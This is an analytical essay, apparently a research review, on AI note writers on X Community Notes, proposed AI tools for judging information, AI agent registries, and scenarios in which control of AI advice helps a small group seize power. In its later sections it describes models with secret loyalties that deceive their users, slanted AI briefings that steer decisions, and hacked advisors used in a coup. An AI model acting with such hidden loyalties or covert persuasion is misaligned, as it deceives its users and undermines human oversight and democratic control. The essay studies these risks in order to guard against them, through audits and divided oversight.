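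X's guide to the algorithm has long given 0.40 as the basic threshold, but the live system is more complicated. It uses regularisation, a penalty on large values that limits the influence of a few ratings, so even a note that everyone liked would score below 0.8. It also runs several versions of the model for different groups of raters and adds further checks. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X displays it. Another filter holds back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, even if most ratings are positive, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

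The Community Notes model adjusts for raters' viewpoints but otherwise gives them all equal influence (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*). A careless or coordinated rater therefore counts as much as a careful one. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had earned its helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. The campaign may not have been the cause, since about 30% of displayed notes later lose that status. Giving careful raters more weight might make such campaigns harder, but whoever defined "careful" would gain a new means of control.

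### X's own AI writer

The platform owns the largest AI writer of notes, the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built with versions of Grok. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed. Outsiders had already noticed the concentration but had not identified its source. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May, and concluded that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street's study described the operators as unknown.

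The Community Writer's team says it uses only the public interface and follows the same rules as other writers. People still have the final say over which notes appear, but a series of models determines which notes they can consider. Over 28 days, the largest feed contained about 683,000 candidate posts. One model selected 17% of them as likely to end up with a helpful note. The writer drafted notes on about 77,000 posts and submitted notes on about 9,000, and its notes were displayed on 946. Another model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

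These filters save volunteers' time. The Community Writer produced more than half of the displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings. But the models learn from what raters approved in the past, so they may learn to avoid subjects on which the two sides rarely agree.

X's quota gives every AI writer a similar incentive. The quota depends on the writer's hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of rejected ones, divided by all the notes that count. A writer with a hit rate of 20% may submit up to 500 notes a day, while one with 2% may submit about six. Renée DiResta, who has long researched election rumours, built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms. Her article *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* explains that it began writing about health because it needed more successes. Raters liked its notes on harmless subjects such as body odour, but reacted badly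 to notes on the safety of COVID vaccines. The quota discouraged election notes without X having to forbid them.

### What the notes achieve

Most evidence on accuracy and effects concerns notes written by people. Miller and colleagues cite Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. They also cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues, who estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. These effects on sharing are large, but people may stop sharing a post out of embarrassment and still believe it.

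A note can't undo the effects a post had before the note appeared. The Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025), a German research institute, found that only 6% of German-language notes were published, at a median of 19 hours after the post. AI writers have helped most by increasing the supply of notes. According to X, the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year after it admitted AI writers. On posts where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. But R Street Institute found that raters were barely faster with AI notes, which waited a median of 6.0 hours from writing to verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human notes.

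Studies disagree about whether X is more likely to display AI notes or human notes. R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, entered their own AI writer and found that X displayed 13.07% of its notes and 18.02% of human notes. R Street's comparison covers different kinds of posts, because AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people write many notes about cryptocurrency scams. Li and Bakker's AI writer submitted its notes later than people did, so they received fewer ratings. Both studies found that raters rejected AI notes less often than human notes. When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, their most common reason was that the post didn't need a note, for example because it was a joke.

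Community Notes works worst on subjects that divide people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and political data from 13 countries in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, and attributed this weakness to the system's requirement for agreement. The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) that NewsGuard found notes on 13 posts that made false claims about the midterms. The other 93.1% had none, which implies a total of about 188 posts. Musk had advanced at least four of the uncorrected claims.

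AI writers improve this somewhat. R Street found that X displayed 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics and 5.7% of human-written ones. But a well-sourced correction still needs support from people who may not want it to be true. Bridging makes it hard for one faction to impose a view, but it also lets a large faction block corrections by refusing to approve them. With a lower threshold, X would display some of those corrections, along with partisan notes like note B.

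### Forethought's five proposals

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes five tools for judging information in *Design Sketches* (2025). The group hopes the tools would deter some public figures from lying, which would also make it harder to gain power by manipulating people's views. *Design Sketches* leaves the risks to a later article. The abuses described below could follow from the designs, but nobody has yet observed them.

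One proposed tool would have browsers show short, sourced notes on misleading claims anywhere on the web. Forethought estimates that this would cost one to ten US cents for a tweet-length post, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. To save time, a model would predict which notes readers with differing views will find helpful, and the browser would display those notes before the readers have responded. Whoever runs the model would control that prediction and could claim a consensus that doesn't exist. If search engines then hid pages with many notes, a tool meant to add context would work as a blacklist.

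**Rhetoric highlighting** software would underline loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support a claim. Writers could use it to fix their drafts, and readers would notice tricks they might otherwise miss. It would be expensive to leave on all the time. In Forethought's example, an hour of reading covers 600 sentences, and each sentence takes five model calls of 1,000 tokens. Those three million tokens would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. The operator would decide which faults to mark and how strictly. A protest leaflet is usually more emotional than a ministry's press release, so even a rule applied equally to both could mark the leaflet more heavily. A school or employer that blocked heavily marked texts would then block mostly protest material.

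**Reliability tracking.** A database would compare public figures' past claims with primary sources, their predictions with events, and their promises with what they did. Voters could see when a confident pundit is usually wrong. Early prototypes exist. Whoever chooses the primary sources controls the scores, which matters most when an official source is false. Suppose a journalist makes 100 true claims, ten of which contradict false government statistics. If the tracker treats those statistics as correct, she scores 90%, while a spokesman who repeats them scores 100%. A platform that recommended only people who scored above 95% would exclude her even though all her claims were true. Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust in disputed areas. This would make an official score less likely, but people could choose sources that favor their own side.

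**Tests of epistemic virtue.** Independent testers would publish rankings of AI models for traits such as calibration (whether claims made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time) and resistance to flattery. In a "flip test", the tester changes only the company or ideology named in a question and checks whether the answer changes. This could have caught a chatbot whose answers protected its owner, as Grok's did in February 2025. Test-makers would choose the questions and define bias. If a government allowed only high-scoring models to be sold, the ranking would become an official standard of truth, much as China's test questions already have.

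Provenance tracing would let readers follow a claim back through every citation to the original evidence. A story printed in 50 newspapers would lose much of its force if all 50 led back to one government script. The shared database of source scores is the point of control. If the system multiplied scores along a chain, lowering one source's score from 0.9 to 0.1 would divide the score of everything that depended on it by nine. A government could therefore try to discredit a human rights group by attacking a single entry. The system could also penalise claims from witnesses who have to stay anonymous.

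Only the first of the five has a version with a mass audience, on X and its imitators. Forethought expects wide adoption to be harder than the engineering, since few people will go looking for such tools. It suggests building them into browsers and platforms that people already use. This would reach far more people but would also give the companies that run those products control of the default settings.

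### When AI agents act for people

An AI agent might read these scores on its user's behalf and then book a venue, sign a petition or contact other people's agents. To do this, it needs shared rules for exchanging messages, called a protocol, and often a way to prove who it works for. It may also need a reputation so other agents can decide whether to deal with it.

X's AI note writers already operate under a small version of this arrangement. According to X's documentation, a developer must enrol a writer with the company before the writer can submit notes. The writer must then pass checks on its 50 most recent notes. For example, at least 95% must have working links, and one of X's models must predict that enough of them will seem helpful. The writer's record then determines how many notes it may submit and which posts it can find through X's feeds. If raters reject eight of the last ten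 notes on which they reached a verdict, the writer's limit drops to two notes a day. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published a note for rating and 19 were still active in June 2026.

| Layer | What exists | What people have proposed | Who could exclude an agent or a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol | Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (2024), which connects models to tools and data; Google's Agent2Agent (2025), which connects agents to one another | Common rules for bargaining and joint action | Any service that refuses to connect |
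| Identity registry | X's enrolment of note writers; public directories of tools for agents | Identities that link an agent to a responsible person across many services | The registry, whoever verifies identities, or a government that licenses them |
| Reputation score | X's hit rate | Scores that follow an agent from one service to another | Whoever defines success, or raters who act together |

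The protocols give their authors limited control, because both have published specifications and anyone can write software that follows them. Whoever runs a registry of agents has more power if large services admit only the agents on it. A registry is useful because a victim of fraud needs to know whose agent took the money, but services also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for users. Amazon argued that agents must identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to admit them. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same access as the user.

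Agents could also make protest easier. In Granovetter's model, cautious citizens stay home because nobody will go first. A tenant could tell her agent that she will attend a protest if 200 neighbours promise to come, and the agents could collect such promises and announce them only when there were enough. Crowdfunding sites already handle pledges of money this way, but no widely used system does it for protests.

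Whoever counted the tenants' promises could report 150 when there were 200, and each tenant would learn only what her own agent told her. A registry could remove the organiser's agent, or a reputation system could mark its invitations as spam. A public list of names would let everyone check the count, but the landlord could use it to choose whom to evict. Cryptographic methods can prove a total without revealing the names, though people would still have to trust whoever decided which agents represented real tenants.

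### How much the safeguards help

X's open code and data have proved useful. Nearly all outside research on Community Notes depends on them, and *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) credits public criticism of slow notes with prompting X to announce a new scoring pilot that November. Meta promises on its *Community Notes* page that the community, not the company, decides what gets written and rated. But Meta and TikTok copied X's system without its data transparency, according to Indicator, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

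Openness has limits even on X. R Street could not tell from the public data who ran the AI writers. X has released the Community Writer's code and prompts, but one of its two writing models has only a short prompt because post-training shaped most of its behaviour, so reading that prompt gives little idea of what the model will write. Publishing the ranking rules helps people who want to game them, but keeping the rules secret would also protect the operator from scrutiny.

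Having several operators helps only if they are independent. X itself ran more than one of its 19 active AI accounts, and outside writers must pass a test that X designed. Competition would offer more protection if several organisations could rank notes using the same public ratings and readers could choose between the rankings. But readers who chose different rankings would no longer see the same notes, so the notes would create less common knowledge.

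Portable records let people take their ratings, or an agent's history, to a rival service. Without them, an agent with years of good reviews on one registry would have to start again elsewhere, so its owner would put up with a lot before leaving. But if every service imported the same score, a single unfair judgment would exclude an agent everywhere. A safer design would carry over the evidence behind a score, such as signed receipts for completed work, and let each service judge it.

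Appeals can correct some of these mistakes. Someone whose post on X receives a note can ask for more raters to review it, but the same crowd and the same algorithm then decide again. An agent removed from a registry would need more, including a written reason, the evidence against it and a reviewer the registry does not control. Appeals would also need to be fast, since a ruling the week after an election comes too late for voters who missed a message. Equal-service duties like those once imposed on telegraph companies could give excluded agents a legal claim, though a registry would still need the power to remove fraudsters.

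The right to leave a service protects a person best when other services are good enough and accept her records. But it can also weaken a system that depends on disagreement. If most people on one side of politics left X, the ranking model would have the same problem as in the one-group example, and the people who stayed would see notes that only their own side had checked.

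## A scenario in which control of AI advice helps a few take power

Nobody has used AI to take over a country, so arguments that someone could rely partly on imagined scenarios. Researchers can still test some of the premises, such as how far an AI system can change people's minds. 80,000 Hours describes Apex AI, a fictional company whose executives come to control nearly every important decision without staging a coup. The story is deliberately simplified and is not a forecast. Rose Hadshar, who wrote it, also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), so the two works are not independent support for the argument.

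### The Apex scenario, 2029 to 2035

| Date | What happens | What control of information adds | What else Apex needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex builds an AI system that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its models improve rapidly. Competitors follow within months. | Nothing yet | A technical breakthrough |
| Soon after | The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council. Apex gets three of its nine seats and supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisors. | Secrecy keeps the public from following events, and Apex gains a hand in the council's briefings | A government decision and a technical lead |
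| By 2032 | AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and unemployment rises. | Little, though most citizens have only weaker AI tools | Automation and wealth |
| 2032 | The president proposes blocking Apex's merger with Paradox AI, which would control 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal dies. | The council's advice secretly favours Apex, and citizens' AI advisors defend the merger | A public that already wants to beat China |
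| By 2035 | The US economy has tripled while others have stagnated. The executives' systems draft proposals, assess them and filter what other council members see. | News, advice and briefings hide how much power the executives have and steer every major decision their way | Economic dominance; the executives could by now seize the council outright |

Apex holds three of the nine seats, so it needs at least two other members to win a vote. Slanted briefings could win their votes without making them loyal to the company. The council's AI systems all run on Apex technology, so one hidden bias reaches every member. This is the risk from economies of scale in Edmond's model.

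Most citizens use advisors from either Apex or Paradox. Both companies want the merger, so being able to choose between them does not protect citizens on this question. Paradox might have been able to detect the slant in Apex's models, but it had no reason to report it.

The merger is the only decision the story describes in detail, but by 2035 slanted advice steers every major one. Apex reached its starting position without slanted advice. It won its council seats through better technology and the government's fear of China, and its wealth came from automation. The story depends on no foreign laboratory, disloyal engineer or sceptical economist exposing the slant in time. That is a large assumption, because economists would probably dispute a forecast of national collapse whatever the council's models predicted.

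### Three routes to concentrated power

80,000 Hours describes three routes by which a small group could gain this much power. In a power grab, the group uses AI to seize an existing institution, for example by taking control of an automated army. Economic forces could make a company or country so rich that it can buy or ignore institutions. Epistemic interference erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests.

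About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. In the economic route to power, a company whose AI systems did much of that work could collect a large share of the money. If such companies also paid most taxes, a government would have less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. In the extreme case, one country or company outgrows everyone else combined. To do so, it would have to start with more than half of world output, stop its technology from spreading and give up some gains from trade.

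Epistemic interference can happen without a plan. AI may change things faster than people can follow, which favours whoever has the best tools for making sense of events. Deliberate forms include secrecy and persuasion campaigns, such as one tailored to each member of Congress that offers money and AI help with re-election. Part of that campaign is closer to bribery than to persuasion, so the routes overlap considerably.

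80,000 Hours thinks epistemic interference probably would not produce extreme concentration of power by itself, though it considers this route the least studied of the three. It gives little argument for this view, but the Apex story suggests one. Deception can stop people from resisting, but it does not provide the money, workers or weapons needed to rule. For example, a company that controlled only the news would still have to obey a president who ignored it.

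The judgement could be wrong if AI became so persuasive that people handed over power voluntarily. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their main analysis. Whether this could happen depends on how persuasive AI systems can become, which researchers have begun to measure.

### How AI could help stage a coup

Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design. They identify three conditions that would make a coup easier.

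The first is loyalty to leaders. A dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Replacing them with AI systems that obeyed one person would remove that check. This could happen without anyone planning it. In one example, an army rushes to buy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Some of the robots then obey an illegal order.

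An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning it appears to serve its users while working for someone else. Suppose a company's chief executive has replaced most of the engineers with obedient AI systems. He tells these systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model passes the loyalty on when it helps train its successor. Years later, the army buys systems descended from that model. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and took so much technical work that coworkers would probably have noticed.

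The last condition is exclusive access to the most capable systems. The research group Epoch AI has projected that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as brains, the company could run between one million and ten billion human-level copies at once. That range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast, but even a million expert workers who might never resign or talk to a journalist would give a great advantage to the few people who could use them.

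Control of advice matters most in an example about a military coup. Most officers rely on the same AI advisor because it is better than its rivals. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who fear being on the losing side may then stand aside, as Singh's theory predicts.

Private answers are normally worse than a broadcast at creating common knowledge, but this case could be an exception because an officer who knows that his colleagues use the same advisor can guess what answers they are getting. He could telephone one of them to check, and a president who reached a television studio could contradict its answers in public. The plotters would still need people or machines to occupy government buildings, though perhaps not many. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now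 Benin, in 1967.

### Why such power might last

Most dictatorships eventually end because the leader dies, allies desert, citizens revolt or another country intervenes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could weaken several of these limits and so produce lock-in, where a set of values or a distribution of power becomes very hard to reverse.

Human supporters can change their minds, but a regime could store a copy of an AI model it trusted and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. AI surveillance and lie detection could identify opponents before they organised. If machines also did the work and the fighting, people would have little to gain by striking. Kuran explained how a government can fall once people stop hiding their discontent, but this regime might survive even if everyone expressed theirs openly.

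Pressure from abroad would disappear if one country came to dominate the world. Two rival governments might have AI systems enforce an agreement between them indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. Rulers might use advances in neuroscience to shape what later generations want.

The paper predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, which would leave legislatures and courts little time to respond. In its example of a twentieth century that ran ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

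Some of these mechanisms might not work for long. A stored model could keep the same instructions for centuries, but nobody knows whether it would apply them as its makers wished once it faced situations they had never imagined. Davidson and colleagues add that if coup leaders controlled only one country, other countries might be able to prevent lock-in. Surveillance could help a regime, but it might also expose people planning a coup. The argument gives good reason to be careful about early decisions that would be hard to undo, but it does not show that any regime could last forever.

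### How persuasive AI systems are

In the Apex story, AI advisors persuade citizens that the merger is in the national interest. Recent experiments give some idea of how realistic this is.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was around 10 points.

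*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether AI could be more persuasive than skilled people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political subject.

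| Who tried to persuade | Preparation | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
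| AI systems | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The AI systems seem to have won simply by writing more. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were very bad at telling when a partner was making things up.

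In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. An earlier British study by Hackenburg's group, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), found that roughly 40% of an AI system's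 effect remained after one month.

A company that wanted to hold public opinion in place would therefore probably have to keep repeating its message. An advisor that people consulted every day would give it the opportunity, but these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people get used to them. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and their conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, while a voter at home can stop after one message.

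The results make it plausible that a trusted advisor could win people over on an unfamiliar subject such as a merger, but they do not suggest that a few conversations could persuade a country to give up elections. Even the 1.9 points that remained are a change in average agreement, not 1.9% of people changing their votes.

More persuasive AI could help small charities and activists if it became cheap. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not remove the developer's advantage, because the developer could still decide which positions its models argue for.

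### Whether attacks on expression come first

If controlling information helps people take power, leaders who want to weaken democracy can be expected to target critics and the press early. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates democracy around the world, described this pattern in its 2021 Democracy Report. Governments typically attacked the media, universities and civil society first, and undermined elections later. In 2010, for example, Hungary's new government put broadcasters under a media council whose members the ruling party had chosen, and in 2011 it replaced the constitution.

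Other countries followed a different order. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez introduced a new constitution in 1999 and expanded the Supreme Court in 2004, but did not take the opposition television channel RCTV off the public airwaves until 2007. Poland's government moved against the constitutional court and public broadcasting within weeks of each other in late 2015.

Even where attacks on expression come first, they may not make the later steps possible. Replacing a broadcaster's managers is often easier than changing how a country votes, so a government may start there. V-Dem also relies heavily on experts' ratings, and experts may notice a raid on a newspaper sooner than a change in how judges are appointed. An attack on the press is therefore a useful warning sign, but its timing is weak evidence that control of information causes democracy to fail.

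### Rival chatbots and open-weight models

One objection to the Apex story is that people who doubt one chatbot can ask another. Rival models sometimes disagree sharply, as Grok and GPT did in Parikh's election test, but they can also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

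Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a question with four options would match a third of the time. The more accurate models tended to make especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

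Neither study was about political manipulation, and similar answers do not show that anyone coordinated them. But a person who checks one chatbot against another may mistake a shared error for confirmation. Comparing models can expose a slant that one company has added, but it is less useful for detecting a slant that all the models have learned, such as one from Chinese state media.

Open-weight models offer another check, because a company cannot secretly change a copy that someone has already downloaded. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the best closed ones on average. But companies may use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, so outsiders may be more than three months behind.

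A short lag could also matter more if progress accelerated. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated. At that pace, nine times the recent one, a model three months behind would be more than two years behind by today's standards.

An older model might still be good enough for many purposes, such as helping a journalist find evidence that a forecast about a merger had left out. Finding a hidden loyalty in a much more capable system would be far harder, and the Apex story depends on nobody outside the company being able to do it.

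### Distrust, force and money

Public distrust might also offer limited protection from slanted advice. Users quickly objected when xAI's changes made Grok behave strangely, but the strangeness was obvious. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. General distrust can help a government, because people who believe no source will struggle to agree on what has happened and act together. Distrust among ordinary citizens would do little to stop Apex if the president and the council still relied on its briefings.

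A more serious objection is that people take power mainly through force and money. Hitler gained control of German radio by becoming chancellor, and slanted news could not have made Hayes president without officials who accepted his disputed votes. Control of information helped both men, but neither could have governed with it alone.

Removing Apex's advantages one at a time shows how far this objection applies. Without its wealth, AI workforce and council seats, Apex would have a persuasive chatbot but no way to turn public approval into control of the government. If it kept those but didn't control AI advice, it would still be rich and powerful, but the president might have blocked the merger and the other six council members could have outvoted it. Slanted advice therefore matters most in the middle of the scenario, when Apex is strong but others could still stop it.

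80,000 Hours also accepts that power may stay widely distributed. AI may never become capable enough to replace most workers, or existing laws and institutions may adapt in time. People who want to seize power might hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn against them.

### Safeguards and who would control them

Davidson and colleagues recommend alignment audits, in which auditors look for hidden objectives in a model. They cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Independent auditors would therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer has. The experiment does not show that, even with this access, they could find a loyalty that a far more capable AI system had designed to escape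 detection.

Developers can also make a loyalty harder to insert by giving different teams control over different stages of training and requiring several people to review the code. After training, they could calculate a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the model's parameters. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty added before the fingerprint was calculated.

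Outsiders could learn from published rules how a model should behave. Davidson and colleagues want these rules to forbid helping with coups or inserting secret loyalties, and they want several independent groups to test whether models follow them. Some misuse would be hard to recognise in a single conversation, because a request for help with lobbying, for example, may be legal. Developers would therefore have to look for patterns across many conversations, which would create new records of what people ask.

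Wider access to capable models would also help in the Apex story. If members of Congress and independent auditors had systems as good as the council's, they could make their own forecasts about the merger. Davidson and colleagues want most planning and strategy tools to be widely available, but would restrict dangerous military and hacking tools to trusted groups, with several bodies supervising their use.

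Governments could also buy AI from several suppliers, provided that the suppliers did not all build on one developer's model.

All these measures give power to whoever carries them out. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger oversight of AI companies could make it easier for government officials to seize power themselves. In the Apex scenario, by contrast, the government sets up the Oversight Council because it fears China, and Apex's executives gain control through it. Even modest oversight involves some of this risk, because an agency that can demand a company's system prompts to search for hidden loyalties can also use what it learns to press for friendlier answers.

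For this reason, Davidson and colleagues advise against putting all advanced AI development into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary. They recognise that a single project could reduce reckless competition and protect models from foreign theft. If a government creates one anyway, they want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it. They also recommend contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous uses.

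Dividing oversight this way would make it harder for one official or executive to act alone. But it would offer much less protection if one party controlled the presidency, the legislature and the appointment of auditors. A determined leader might also abolish the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some of these would be hard for one person to remove, and that many people would try to seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity.
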